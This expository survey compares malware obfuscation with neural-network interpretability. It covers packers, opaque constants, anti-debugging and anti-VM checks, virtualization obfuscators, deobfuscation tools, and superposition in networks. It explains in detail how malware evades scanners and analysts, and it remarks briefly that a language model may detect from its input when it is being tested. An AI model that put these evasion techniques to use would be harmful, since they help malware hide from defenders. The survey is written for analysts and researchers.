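Opaque predicates are prominent in the research literature, but Roundy and Miller could not confirm any in the packers they studied. They examined 12 of the 15 packing tools that a 2008 Panda Research survey had found most often in malware. They used a version of their analysis tool Dyninst, which they had adapted for hostile code, to study the code each packer adds to a program.

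| Practice | Assumption it breaks | Frequency in the 12 packers |
|---|---|---|
| Call instructions used for something other than an ordinary function call | The program resumes after the call | 7% of calls on average |
| Calls and jumps to an address held in a register or memory | The instruction contains its destination | All packers. In the three smallest, 92% of calls, and about 10% in the others |
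| Code shared between functions | Each instruction belongs to one function | 7 packers |
| Overlapping blocks of instructions | Each byte belongs to one instruction | 3 packers |
| Disguised constants | Important numbers are visible in the code | Half the packers, a third extensively |
| Opaque predicates | A condition can have either outcome | None confirmed |

Roundy and Miller warn that they may have missed some opaque predicates, because these look much like ordinary error handling, which may also never run. A more common source of confusion was code that continued straight into bytes the program had not yet decrypted. ASProtect, for example, has seven unpacking loops in a row, each decrypting the next. A disassembler that continues past the end of the first loop decodes encrypted bytes as if they were instructions.

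Some of these practices also save space. The smallest packers probably use so many indirect calls because they take fewer bytes than direct ones. FSG fits all its added code into 158 bytes, and its unusual instructions make that code much harder to analyze than its length suggests. Malware authors use FSG to hide code, but part of its opacity seems to be a side effect of compression.

UPX, the most popular packer with malware authors, used no tricks beyond packing. Roundy and Miller's figures describe particular versions of public tools and may be a poor guide to private packers or malware in 2026.

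### How far static analysis can go

Moser, Kruegel and Kirda (2007), in *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection*, took the attacker's role to find out what a more determined malware author could do. Their basic technique is the opaque constant, which replaces a fixed number in a program with a calculation that always produces that number. The numbers they hid included jump destinations, variable locations and the addresses through which a program calls Windows functions.

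The team obfuscated three worms and tested them on four commercial virus scanners, all of which had recognized the originals. Two scanners missed all three worms and the other two missed one each. The more successful scanners had matched bytes in the worms' data, which the obfuscation had not changed.

A more advanced research detector also missed all three. It looked for a program that gets its own file name from Windows and then copies that file elsewhere. Because the obfuscation hid jump destinations, IDA Pro couldn't follow the program's control flow and fell back on linear sweep, which produced so many errors that the calls to Windows disappeared from the disassembly. When the team stopped hiding the jump destinations, the detector still couldn't identify which Windows functions the worm was calling. Even with that information, it could not have confirmed that both calls used the same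 file name, because the obfuscation also hid where that variable was stored.

The researchers also wanted a constant that was mathematically hard to recover, so they used 3SAT, a standard problem in computer science. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. The obfuscator picks a formula that has no solution. When the program runs, it fills in the variables at random and sets the constant to 0 if any clause fails. Some clause always fails, so the constant is always 0, but to prove this without running the code, a tool has to show that the formula has no solution.

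Computer scientists know of no fast method that solves every 3SAT problem, which is why Moser and colleagues call their constant provably hard to analyze. However, this difficulty applies to the general problem, and particular formulas can be easy. An analyst could also try a few random inputs, get 0 each time and guess that the result is always 0. To make such trials misleading, the team mixed in formulas that do have solutions and had earlier parts of the program supply those solutions.

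The overhead was moderate. The simpler constants increased code size by an average of 237%, and processor-heavy programs took about 50% longer to run. Large 3SAT formulas could make the code up to 30 times bigger, but they usually added little time because the program stops evaluating a formula at the first clause that fails.

The experiment involved only three worms, but it shows that detectors can reliably recognize the original malware and still miss a disguised copy. Moser and colleagues concluded that analysts also need to run suspicious programs. The processor has to calculate a hidden jump's destination to execute the jump, so a tool monitoring the run can record the address.

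### Checks for debuggers and virtual machines

Because analysts run malware to study it, many malicious programs check whether they are being observed. They often check a block of settings that Windows keeps in the memory of every running program. *A Study of Evasive Behaviors in Commercial Packers* (Coccia, 2022) lists three places in this block that can reveal a debugger. One is a flag that Windows sets to 1 when a debugger is present. The other two record how Windows prepared the program's memory, which it does differently under a debugger. An analyst can set these values back to normal before the program reads them.

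Other checks look for side effects of debugging. Stepping through a program one instruction at a time is slow, so the program can read the clock twice and check whether too much time has passed. An analyst can counter this by controlling the clock readings the program receives.

A program can also detect breakpoints, which a debugger usually sets by replacing the first byte of an instruction with a byte that interrupts the program. To do so, the program adds up its own bytes and compares the total, or checksum, with the correct value. The standard countermeasure is to keep two copies of the code. The processor executes the copy with the breakpoints, while reading the code as data returns the unmodified copy.

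ASProtect avoids some breakpoints without detecting them. It copies the first few instructions of a Windows function into its own memory, executes them there and jumps into the middle of the original. In the Photoshop example, a breakpoint at the start of MessageBoxA would not fire if the program used this trick. Dyninst handles this trick by watching for jumps into any part of the function.

Analysts usually run malware in a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on a real one, because they can restore it to a clean state afterwards. Malware can check for a virtual machine by querying the processor for signs of virtualization software, or by searching for the files, drivers and device names of known virtualization products. If it finds them, it may exit or do something harmless. These signs don't reliably indicate an analyst, because many companies also run ordinary servers in virtual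 machines.

Analysts can remove the telltale names, use a physical computer, or observe the virtual machine from outside, where the malware can't easily detect the monitoring software. According to Roundy and Miller, outside observation is nearly undetectable, although nobody can guarantee that malware won't detect it. It is less convenient because the tool reads raw memory and has to work out which programs and files the contents belong to.

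Similar checks are now common on phones. Asghari and Zhao (2025), in *To Unpack or Not to Unpack*, examined 12,341 Android apps and found that nearly half of those from Chinese app stores used commercial packing services, while the share elsewhere was much lower. These packers look for a debugger in the system's process records and search memory for traces of Frida, a popular tool for monitoring apps. Some also check for the configuration files of particular unpackers. Youpk, an unpacker whose developers claimed it supported the Ijiami packer, recovered no code from 86% of the 120 Ijiami apps tested.

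Asghari and Zhao therefore leave the app packed. Their tool, Purifire, runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and intercepts the packer's checks so that Frida can run undetected. They report that this helped earlier research tools find much more in packed apps. Someone still has to work out what each packer checks and write a rule for it, and the packing companies can then add new checks.

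### Assumptions that fail without an adversary

Each of these tricks exploits an assumption built into a tool, such as that the program resumes after a call or that reading a clock gives the true time. These assumptions are usually reasonable because compilers and ordinary programmers respect them, but a malware author only has to find one that the processor doesn't enforce.

Trained neural networks give an adversary fewer ways to mislead analysis tools. The file lists each block of weights with its dimensions, and the architecture determines how the software uses it, so there is no equivalent of a disassembler starting one byte too late. By default, a network also can't check whether it is being observed, because recording its activations doesn't change the calculation and the weights can't read a clock or search for a debugger. A language model may still detect from its input text that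 it is probably being tested.

Interpretability researchers also rely on assumptions, which can be wrong even when nobody is exploiting them. Researchers often label a neuron by collecting the inputs that activate it most and looking for what they have in common. Suppose a researcher studying the first nine-number network from the opening section has only the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). The neuron h₁ takes the values 0, 1 and 1, so the label "exactly one input is on" fits all three. But h₁ actually counts how many inputs are on. Its value on (1, 1) is 2, and the label seemed right only because the data left out that case.

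*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) documented this problem in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. For each of four text sources, including Wikipedia and a collection of books, the researchers listed the sentences that most activated a given neuron and looked for a pattern. They often found a clear one, but the same neuron seemed to represent unrelated concepts in different sources. Combinations of neurons produced the same effect.

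The researchers attributed the illusion partly to the data. Each source covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences, and sentences from different sources tend to occupy different regions of BERT's activation space. The most active examples from one source can therefore resemble each other for reasons that don't apply elsewhere, and a researcher who used only Wikipedia would have had no sign of this.

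In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested the related assumption that a readable label is evidence of something the network has learned. Sparse autoencoders, a newer method, rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers often have a language model describe each direction and then score how well the description predicts when the direction is active. Heap's team applied this procedure to trained language models and to copies with random weights, which had learned nothing, and in many cases the scores were similar.

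One possible explanation is that text has structure, some of which survives even a random calculation. A direction that responds to a particular word may then get an accurate label even if the trained network doesn't use it. A simple way to detect this problem is to compare the results with those from a random network. Another test is activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value from another run to see whether the output changes.

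## How virtualization obfuscators replace the instruction set

A virtualization obfuscator translates selected machine code into a private instruction set, deletes the original, and adds an interpreter that carries out the new instructions one at a time. Packing and anti-disassembly tricks, by contrast, only hide the original instructions. The translated code is called bytecode, and analysts call the interpreter a virtual machine. It imitates an invented processor and is much smaller than the simulated computers on which analysts run malware.

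Some malware developers build their own virtualization obfuscators. According to Virus Bulletin's *Deobfuscating virtualized malware using Hex Rays Decompiler*, they design an imaginary processor, write a translator from x86 to its instruction set, write an emulator for it and embed the emulator in the malware. Others use commercial products such as VMProtect, Themida and Code Virtualizer. *VMHunt* (2018) cites a study in which most test programs terminated abnormally once the level of virtualization reached 30%, and reports that malware developers therefore virtualize only key parts of a program.

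### A virtual machine with four instructions

Suppose a function takes a number x and returns 2x + 1. If x is in the register ecx, an x86 processor needs two instructions:

```
lea   eax, [ecx+ecx+1]
ret
```

An obfuscator could replace them with seven bytes of bytecode:

3C 3C 07 5E 01 07 F2

These bytes mean nothing without the interpreter, which is written here in C for readability:

```
int run(int x) {
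    int stack[8], sp = 0, vpc = 0;
    for (;;) {
        switch (code[vpc++]) {
        case 0x3C: stack[sp++] = x;                 break;
        case 0x5E: stack[sp++] = code[vpc++];       break;
        case 0x07: sp--; stack[sp-1] += stack[sp];  break;
        case 0xF2: return stack[sp-1];
        }
    }
}
```

The array `code` holds the bytecode. The variable `vpc` is the virtual program counter, which records the position of the next byte. The switch statement is the dispatcher. It reads a byte and selects one of four handlers, each of which carries out one virtual instruction. Here 3C puts x on a stack of intermediate values, 5E puts the next byte there as a constant, 07 replaces the top two values with their sum, and F2 returns the result. For x = 5 the run looks like this:

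| vpc | Bytes | Handler | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3C | push x | 5 |
| 1 | 3C | push x | 5, 5 |
| 2 | 07 | add | 10 |
| 3 | 5E 01 | push 1 | 10, 1 |
| 5 | 07 | add | 11 |
| 6 | F2 | return | returns 11 |

Real handlers can be nearly as simple. OpenRCE's *Part 1*, from a series of articles on VMProtect, lists one that does the same job as 5E:

```
mov   eax, [esi]      ; read a constant from the bytecode
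add   esi, 4          ; move the virtual program counter past it
sub   ebp, 4          ; make room on the virtual stack
mov   [ebp+0], eax    ; store the constant there
```

### What a disassembler shows

A disassembler can translate every instruction of this interpreter correctly without showing that the function computes 2x + 1, because the seven bytes that encode the computation appear as data. Changing the fifth byte from 01 to 03 makes the function return 2x + 3, but the disassembly of the interpreter stays the same.

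Analysts often draw a program as a control-flow graph, in which arrows show where execution can pass from one block of instructions to another. The original function's graph is a single block with no branches. The graph of its replacement has a loop, a dispatcher and four handlers, and it would have the same shape for any other program written in the same four instructions. *Static Detection of Core Structures in Tigress Virtualization-Based Obfuscation* (2026) shows that a compiler may turn the dispatcher's switch into nested conditional jumps.

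A memory dump doesn't help either, because the two original instructions are never in memory. An analyst can still step through the program in a debugger, but will mostly see the interpreter fetching and decoding bytes. Coogan, Lu and Debray (2011) found in *Deobfuscation of Virtualization-Obfuscated Software* that a small factorial program that executed 92 instructions before obfuscation executed 15,365 under VMProtect and 172,249 under Code Virtualizer.

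What an analyst learns from one protected file also helps little with the next, because the obfuscator chooses the details of the language at random. The byte 12 might mean addition in one file and multiplication in another. *XuanJia* (2026), which presents a new obfuscator, adds that such tools usually embed as few distinct handlers as possible, to keep analysts from reconstructing the whole instruction set from a single sample.

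### Translating the bytecode back

The most direct response is to learn the private language and write a compiler for it. Rolf Rolles did this for VMProtect in *Unpacking Virtualization Obfuscators* (2009). An analyst first has to work out by hand what each of the interpreter's handlers does, but only once per obfuscator, since the languages in different files derive from a common template. For each file, the analyst then finds where ordinary code enters the virtual machine, matches byte values to handlers, disassembles the bytecode, simplifies the result and generates x86 code.

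Matching the handlers was easy in files made with VMProtect's demonstration version, where the handlers were identical and only their order changed. The paid version inserted junk instructions into them and disguised constants with arithmetic that differed from file to file. But every instruction of the plain handler was still there unchanged, so Rolles could search for the known sequences and choose the longest match. An obfuscator that rewrote the handlers' instructions would defeat this kind of matching.

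The simplification step uses standard compiler techniques. Applied to the toy bytecode, it pairs each value that an instruction takes off the stack with the instruction that put it there:

```
push x
push x
add          t1 = x + x
push 1
add          t2 = t1 + 1
return       return t2
```

Substituting t1 into t2 leaves `return x + x + 1`, with no stack operations. In Rolles's example, a sequence of pushes, pops and additions reduces to one statement that subtracts a constant from the stack pointer.

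VMProtect's language also lacks many familiar operations and builds them from others. For instance, it has no AND, but it has NOR, which gives 1 only where both input bits are 0. NOR of a value with itself flips every bit, so a AND b becomes NOR(NOR(a, a), NOR(b, b)). A translator has to recognize such patterns and convert them back.

The recovered listing that Rolles prints is almost identical to the original code, but it lowers the stack pointer by 84 bytes instead of 88. This is probably because the virtual machine had already moved the pointer by four bytes when it read the value, and the translation did not account for this. Such a small error would be easy to overlook in a long program. Rolles gives no success rate.

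### Identifying the interpreter automatically

Also in 2009, Sharif and colleagues automated much of the manual work. Their method starts from a trace, a recording of every instruction the program executes. In a trace of the toy function, the interpreter reads the bytes of `code` in order, and every byte except the constant 01 determines which handler runs next. A tool that follows these data flows can locate the bytecode, divide it into instructions and work out what each one does. Coogan's team reports that the method recovers most or all of the original instructions when the interpreter has the structure the method is designed for.

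Obfuscator developers responded by changing the interpreter's structure. In a threaded interpreter, each handler ends with its own copy of the dispatch code and jumps directly to the next handler, so there is no central loop to find. A malware author can also put one virtual machine inside another, which makes it hard to tell which interpreter is fetching a given instruction.

WeLiveSecurity (2022), the security company ESET's research blog, describes the malware Wslink, which uses several layers of virtualization. Its protected files contained no section names or other clear signs of a known obfuscator. The researchers built a semiautomatic method for analyzing the code, which they demonstrated on parts of it, but they had little reason to finish the analysis because they found an unobfuscated sample.

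### Working backwards from system calls

Coogan's team tried to avoid assumptions about the interpreter. To do harm, malware has to make system calls, which are requests for the operating system to do things such as open files or send data. The team's tool therefore records a trace, finds the system calls, and works backwards from the values passed to them, keeping only the instructions that produced those values.

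Suppose the program prints the toy function's result, 11. The tool would trace the 11 back to an addition of 10 and 1, the 1 to a byte of the bytecode, the 10 to an addition of 5 and 5, and the 5 to the input. It would discard the instructions that advance `vpc` and `sp`, because they determine only where a value is stored. It would also ignore which branch led to each handler. A conventional version of this analysis would follow those branches and keep most of the interpreter, because every handler runs only when the dispatcher selects it.

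The tool then has to find the program's real decisions separately. The x86 processor records the outcome of a comparison in a flags register, so the tool checks whether a jump's destination depends on a recorded outcome, even through several intermediate steps.

| Program and obfuscator | Instructions executed originally | After obfuscation | Kept by the tool | Original instructions matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
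| Factorial, VMProtect | 92 | 15,365 | 222 | 54 |
| Factorial, Code Virtualizer | 92 | 172,249 | 48,720 | 56 |
| MD5 checksum, VMProtect | 2,257 | 77,219 | 5,347 | 1,700 |
| MD5 checksum, Code Virtualizer | 2,257 | 5,732,714 | 2,613,431 | 2,099 |

Across six programs, including two pieces of malware, the tool matched between 38% and 75% of the original instructions under VMProtect and removed at least 95% of the added ones. Under Code Virtualizer it matched more, between 61% and 93%, but it also kept many other instructions, leaving an analyst 48,720 to read for the factorial program. The matching compared only the type of operation, such as "add", and ignored the values used.

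Code Virtualizer interfered more with the analysis because it creates artificial connections between the program and the interpreter. For example, it may replace the constant 1 with a variable that it increments and decrements before each use, so that all those changes seem to affect the result. Coogan and colleagues acknowledge that an obfuscator could do this to most instructions and make their tool nearly useless. The tool also ran out of memory on the MD5 program until the researchers spent about an hour simplifying some expressions by hand.

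### Replacing the input with a symbol

Symbolic execution follows a program's instructions while treating an input as an unknown, so the result is a formula instead of a number. Salwan and colleagues applied it to virtualized code in 2018. Jonathan Salwan's *VMProtect devirtualization*, a public tool based on this approach, replaces any expression that doesn't depend on the function's input with its value. This works because the interpreter's bookkeeping usually doesn't depend on that input. In the toy function, `vpc`, `sp` and the bytecode are the same for every x, so they become constants and the formula (x + x) + 1 remains.

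A branch makes this harder because the input affects which bytecode comes next, and a single trace shows only one outcome. The usual remedy is to reverse the condition and use an automatic solver to find an input that takes the other path. *Pushan* (Sudhir, Basque and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where this fails. The program hashes a number and prints "Correct!" if the result equals a stored value. The solver found no suitable 64-bit input within three hours, even on the version without obfuscation.

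In *A Core-Structure-Based Automated Deobfuscation Tool for Commercial Virtualization Obfuscation Analysis*, Kim, Lee and Cho (2026) also report that Salwan's tool handled all six of its own sample traces but timed out on two when they obfuscated the programs again with threaded VMProtect.

The tool VMPredator assumes only that the virtual machine has an entry, an exit and handlers that write their results to the virtual stack or virtual registers. It finds each such write in a trace, goes back to the preceding indirect jump and treats the instructions between them as one handler. It correctly recovered the final register values for 1,048 of 1,051 test programs with 20 instructions each. It failed on the other three because it replaced deeply nested formulas with constants.

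These programs were tiny, though, and the output was still long. For 20 original instructions, VMPredator reduced a trace of 15,262 lines to 2,461, or more than 120 lines per original instruction. It also leaves branch recovery to future work.

Sudhir's team did not use traces and built on an idea that Kinder (2012) had tested on a toy program in *Towards Static Analysis of Virtualization-Obfuscated Binaries*. A static analysis usually keeps one record for each location in the code. The toy machine's addition handler runs twice, first on 5 and 5 and then on 10 and 1. A single record mixes these cases, so the analysis gives 6, 10, 11 and 15 as possible sums and can't determine whether the program returns after the first addition or the second. Kinder instead keeps a separate record for each position of the virtual program counter.

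Pushan, the new tool, examines each combination of interpreter block and bytecode position at most once. At a branch, it records both outcomes without working out which inputs lead there, so it doesn't have to reverse the hash function. The resulting graph may include paths that no input can make the program follow. Pushan then removes the interpreter's operations and produces C-like code.

The researchers tested Pushan on 1,000 programs protected with Tigress, an academic obfuscator. It fully analyzed 988, while Salwan's method recovered complete control-flow graphs for only 68. On 28 files protected with VMProtect or Themida, Pushan's graph matched the original exactly in 17 cases and was highly similar in the other 11. The researchers also used Pushan to analyze a VMProtect-protected file that had been on VirusTotal since 2018.

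Pushan still depends on some knowledge of how obfuscators work. It uses hand-written rules to find the virtual program counter, relies on each virtual machine having one, and requires someone to unpack the file first. It also leaves some of the obfuscator's deliberately complicated formulas in its output.

### Guessing a handler's formula from examples

Those complicated formulas often mix ordinary arithmetic with operations on individual bits. For example, a + b always equals (a XOR b) + 2(a AND b), and an obfuscator can apply such identities repeatedly until a simple addition becomes a page-long formula. Symbolic execution then returns that formula instead of the original addition.

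In program synthesis, the method behind the 2017 tool Syntia, the analyst runs a handler on sample inputs and searches for a short expression that gives the same outputs. Suppose the disguised handler turns 10 and 1 into 11. Addition, OR and XOR all fit, but a second sample, in which 5 and 5 give 10, rules out OR and XOR. The length of the disguised formula doesn't affect the search, which uses only the handler's inputs and outputs.

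But no number of samples proves that the answer is right, because a handler could behave like addition on every tested pair and do something else for one rare value. The method also works only when the true expression is short, because the number of candidates grows very quickly with length. An obfuscator can exploit this by making each handler do something too complex for a short expression to describe. Loki, an obfuscator from 2022, is designed to resist both synthesis and symbolic execution, and Sudhir and colleagues note that several other recent designs specifically target symbolic execution.

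### Language models as deobfuscators

A language model can suggest readable code without anyone writing rules for a particular obfuscator. However, two of the main tests from 2025 and 2026 used only O-LLVM, which doesn't virtualize code. O-LLVM adds dead branches behind opaque predicates (bogus control flow), replaces simple operations with longer equivalents (instruction substitution), and cuts a function into pieces, with a loop that selects the next piece (control-flow flattening). The loop resembles a dispatcher, but the pieces are still ordinary machine code.

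*Deconstructing Obfuscation* (Tkachenko, Suskevic and Adolphi, 2025) tested eight commercial models on the disassembly of one short function and graded them by how much expert help they needed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet removed bogus control flow unaided, and GPT-4.5, o1 and Grok 3 removed flattening unaided. When the researchers combined all three techniques, every model failed. GPT-4o also struggled with bogus control flow alone. It treated the condition that x(x − 1) is even as if it could fail, although it is always true, and its final answer had a comment in place of the function's arithmetic. The models date from March 2025 or earlier, so these failures are weak evidence about what models can do in October 2026.

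Larger tests give higher scores, but the scores measure different things. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) evaluates nine models on a collection of more than two million obfuscated programs derived from 2,092 originals. At the highest level of obfuscation, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 62.89% for preserving the program's meaning, compared with 58.30% for ChatDEOB, a model trained for deobfuscation. This score combines measures of how similar the recovered code is to the original. Code that closely resembles the original can still give wrong answers, so the score isn't the percentage of programs recovered.

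In *Rethinking Neural Decompilation*, Mächtle, Sriram and colleagues (2026) used a stricter criterion, requiring the recovered code to compile and pass tests. A specialized decompilation model wrote 100 versions of each of 1,000 functions obfuscated with O-LLVM. Selecting the version with the highest probability under the model gave correct code for 58.1% of functions, or 77.1% after further training on obfuscated code. Running the versions and comparing their outputs with known correct results raised this to 88.8%. Analysts rarely have such results for unknown malware, as the researchers point out, so 77.1% is probably the more relevant figure.

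In *Towards LLM-Based Analysis of Virtualization-Obfuscated Code Through Automated Data Generation*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) trained BERT to label blocks of assembly from virtualized code as a dispatcher, a handler, an entry, an exit or something else, and it was right 99.8% of the time. In the toy example, such a model would label the switch statement and the four handlers, but the labels wouldn't show what any handler does or that the bytecode computes 2x + 1.

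All of An's training and test files came from Tigress. Starting from random weights instead of BERT's pretrained ones made almost no difference, which suggests that the blocks have repetitive patterns that are easy to learn. The result therefore may not carry over to commercial obfuscators such as VMProtect, although the team says its framework can be extended to them.

For now, language models may be more useful after a conventional tool has removed the interpreter. Sudhir's team used one to simplify the C-like code that Pushan had recovered from the malware sample.

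### A network's interpreter is already public

Olah's comparison of a neural network's architecture to a virtual machine suggests one way in which a trained network resembles virtualized code. Disassembling the software that runs a language model yields routines that multiply and add large blocks of numbers, and these routines would be the same if the model had learned from different text.

VMProtect mainly hides the interpreter's language. Once an analyst knows that 07 means addition, they can easily see that the 10 on the virtual stack is 2x. Researchers who have a neural network's weights normally know its architecture too, and its operations are simple. They can work out exactly how any activation was computed but may still not know what it represents.

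The methods that strip away an interpreter would also remove little from a neural network. Salwan's tool can discard the virtual machine's bookkeeping because that bookkeeping doesn't depend on the input, and Coogan's can discard instructions that never affect a system call. In an ordinary network, however, most activations depend on the input and contribute to the output. Symbolic execution of a language model would therefore produce a correct formula with about as many terms as the model has weights.

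## How training makes a network hard to read without anyone intending it

Individual neurons are the obvious place to start when working out what a network's activations represent. Some are easy to label, but others respond to unrelated things. For example, Dreyer and colleagues found a neuron in the image classifier ResNet50 that responded strongly to both lipstick and wild boars, a case discussed in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026).

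This is a polysemantic neuron, although the idea predates the term. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces it to early neural network research, including work by Hinton in 1981, and notes that neuroscientists call the same phenomenon in brains mixed selectivity. The people who trained ResNet50 did not set out to create a neuron that detects both lipstick and boars. Researchers have proposed several explanations for such neurons, and more than one may be right.

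### Five features in two dimensions

The best-known explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it in very small networks, using artificial data so that they knew what the features were. The network compresses a list of feature values, x, into a shorter list, h, and then tries to restore the original:

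```
h  = W x
x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b)
```

Each column of the table of weights W is the direction that represents one feature. Multiplying h by Wᵀ measures it along each of these directions, and b is a list of adjustable constants. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′.

The researchers gave such a network five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, and only two hidden dimensions. In the best solution, the five features' directions pointed to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72° apart.

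Suppose each direction has a length of 1 and b is zero. If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, the reading for any other feature is the cosine of the angle between that feature's direction and feature 1's. If two features are active, their contributions to each reading add up.

| Feature | Direction | Reading with 1 active | Output | Reading with 1 and 3 active | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
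| 1 | 0° | 1 | 1 | 0.191 | 0.191 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.309 | 0.309 | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| 3 | 144° | −0.809 | 0 | 0.191 | 0.191 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.809 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 288° | 0.309 | 0.309 | −0.5 | 0 |

When only feature 1 is active, the network reports it correctly but also gives weak false signals, called interference, for its two neighbors. When features 1 and 3 are both active, the network's strongest output is for feature 2, which is absent. The directions for features 1 and 3 point mostly away from each other, so the output for each is only 1 − 0.809 = 0.191. Feature 2's direction lies between them and receives 0.309 from each, for a total of 0.618.

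Even a better method of reading h could not always recover which features were active. Directions 1 and 3 add up to a vector that points exactly along direction 2, with 0.618 of its length. In Elhage's experiments, an active feature could take any value between 0 and 1, so features 1 and 3 at full strength would produce the same activations as feature 2 at 0.618. A packer can't lose information about the program in this way, because the stub has to restore working instructions.

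### Why sparse data favor overlap

These errors persist through training because they are rare when the data are sparse, meaning each feature is usually absent. If each of the five features is present 5% of the time, independently of the others, exactly one is present in 20.4% of inputs and exactly two in 2.1%. Only half of the possible pairs cause the serious error. The other half are pairs of neighbors, and when both neighbors are present, their outputs are each 1.309, slightly too high, and the other outputs are zero.

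The network could instead give two features directions at right angles and drop the other three. It would then recover the first two perfectly, but its best output for each of the others would be a constant equal to that feature's average value. The next table compares the average total squared error of the two arrangements when each feature is either 0 or 1.

| Chance that a feature is present | Two features kept, three dropped | Pentagon |
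|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.030 | 0.010 |
| 5% | 0.143 | 0.060 |
| 20% | 0.480 | 0.347 |
| 50% | 0.750 | 1.176 |

The pentagon has the lower error when each feature is present less than about a third of the time. Elhage's trained networks showed a similar trend. On dense data, a network with five features and two dimensions represented the two most important features at right angles and did not represent the rest. As the data became sparser, it represented more features, in overlapping directions.

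A network can also filter out some of the interference. Elhage and colleagues found that training made b slightly negative, which pushed small false readings below zero. Training also lengthened the directions to compensate. In the 0-or-1 example, making the directions about 20% longer and setting b to −0.447 removes all errors when only one feature is present. At 5%, this halves the pentagon's average error to 0.030.

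The filtering depends on the rule that replaces negative results with zero. Without it, the two readings of −0.809 would also count as errors, and the total squared error with one active feature would be 1.5 instead of 0.19. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) reports that, in general, the best solution for networks without such a rule keeps as many of the most important features as there are dimensions and discards the others.

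Two dimensions are an extreme case. In 1,000 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by only about 0.03, so a network can store many more features with little interference between any two. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes how many dimensions a network needs if a single linear formula has to read every possible combination of active features. The number grows roughly with the square of the number of features active at once, but only with the logarithm of the total number stored.

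Elhage and colleagues thought the neat shapes might be partly specific to toy models, and called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks." Even in two dimensions, training often missed the best arrangement, so they repeated it and kept the run with the lowest loss.

### Overlap in language models

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, looked for superposition in four families of open language models. These models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A typical model has more than 50,000 tokens but at most a few thousand dimensions in which to represent them, so the tokens' directions can't all be at right angles to one another. Liu's team found that the models represented their tokens with overlapping directions, instead of representing the common tokens without overlap and neglecting the rare ones. The paper calls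 this strong superposition.

The team also built toy models with adjustable overlap. Among models of the same width, those with more superposition had lower loss. When superposition was strong, loss was inversely proportional to width over a wide range of conditions, because wider models allow smaller overlaps. In the language models, loss was inversely proportional to width to the power of 0.91, close to the predicted power of 1.

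This is good evidence that overlapping directions are normal in language models and may be useful to them. Shi and colleagues point out that the analysis uses the language-model head, which turns the final activations into predictions, and treats each token as one feature. Features in the middle layers, where researchers look for more abstract concepts, can't be counted this way because nobody has a list of them. A matching exponent also doesn't prove that interference causes the loss.

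### Limited capacity and chance

Superposition implies that a network mixes features because it is short of dimensions. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat this as a budgeting problem. They define a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension it occupies:

Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

Here wᵢ is the direction of feature i, and the sum includes the feature itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. In the pentagon, each feature has a capacity of 1 / (1 + 2 × 0.309² + 2 × 0.809²) = 0.4, so the five capacities add up to 2, the number of available dimensions. The total cannot exceed the number of dimensions.

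Loss is lowest when moving a little capacity from one feature to another would not reduce it further. Scherlis's team worked out how capacity is divided in a toy network that computes a weighted sum of squared features, where each feature's weight is its importance. The most important features each get a whole dimension, the least important get none, and those in between may share dimensions.

Features share dimensions only if their kurtosis is above 3. Kurtosis measures how much of a feature's variation comes from rare, large values. If a feature is nonzero with probability p, and is then equally likely to be 1 or −1, its kurtosis is 1/p, so such features can share dimensions only if they are nonzero less than a third of the time. A feature that is nonzero 5% of the time shares dimensions if its importance is between about 10% and 100% of the level at which it would get a whole dimension.

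On this account, a network with enough neurons could give each feature its own neuron. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) showed that features can still end up sharing one. Before training, the weights are random, so some neuron will happen to respond to lipstick slightly more than the others. Training strengthens that response. If something also pushes the network to keep few neurons active, such as a penalty added to the loss, the other neurons gradually stop responding to lipstick. If the neuron that starts out most responsive to lipstick also happens to be the most responsive to wild boars, it can end up representing both.

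With m neurons, two given features have a 1 in m chance of starting with the same strongest neuron, and n features form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A network with 256 features and 4,096 neurons should therefore start with about eight colliding pairs, even though it has 16 neurons for every feature. About half of these collisions should survive training, because the network can still distinguish two features that push the same neuron in opposite directions. If they push it in the same direction, one usually displaces the other.

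This explanation works best for features that rarely occur together. If lipstick and wild boars often appeared in the same picture, sharing a neuron would cause errors, and training would tend to separate them. Lecomte and colleagues offer chance as a cause in addition to limited capacity. Finding a polysemantic neuron doesn't reveal which cause produced it. Shi and colleagues note that demonstrating superposition requires showing that the network holds more recoverable features than dimensions.

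"What Causes Polysemanticity?" calls polysemanticity "incidental" when it arises even though the network has enough neurons to represent each feature separately. Incidental opacity is a broader category that also includes superposition, which results from a shortage of dimensions, not from an attempt to frustrate an analyst.

### Neurons that only look mixed

Some neurons may seem to combine unrelated concepts because researchers have misidentified the feature. A neuron that responds to "bank" in sentences about lenders and in sentences about rivers may represent the word itself. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tested this with 407 words that have at least two distinct meanings. They compared neuron activations for the same word used in different senses and for different words used in the same sense.

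In all nine language models tested, which had 110 million to 70 billion weights, the same word in two senses produced more similar activations than two words with the same meaning. In the largest, LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarities were 0.117 and 0.076, respectively. About 57% of the input pairs that activated supposedly polysemantic neurons shared a word form. In sparse autoencoders, 18% to 36% of active features also failed to separate a word's meanings.

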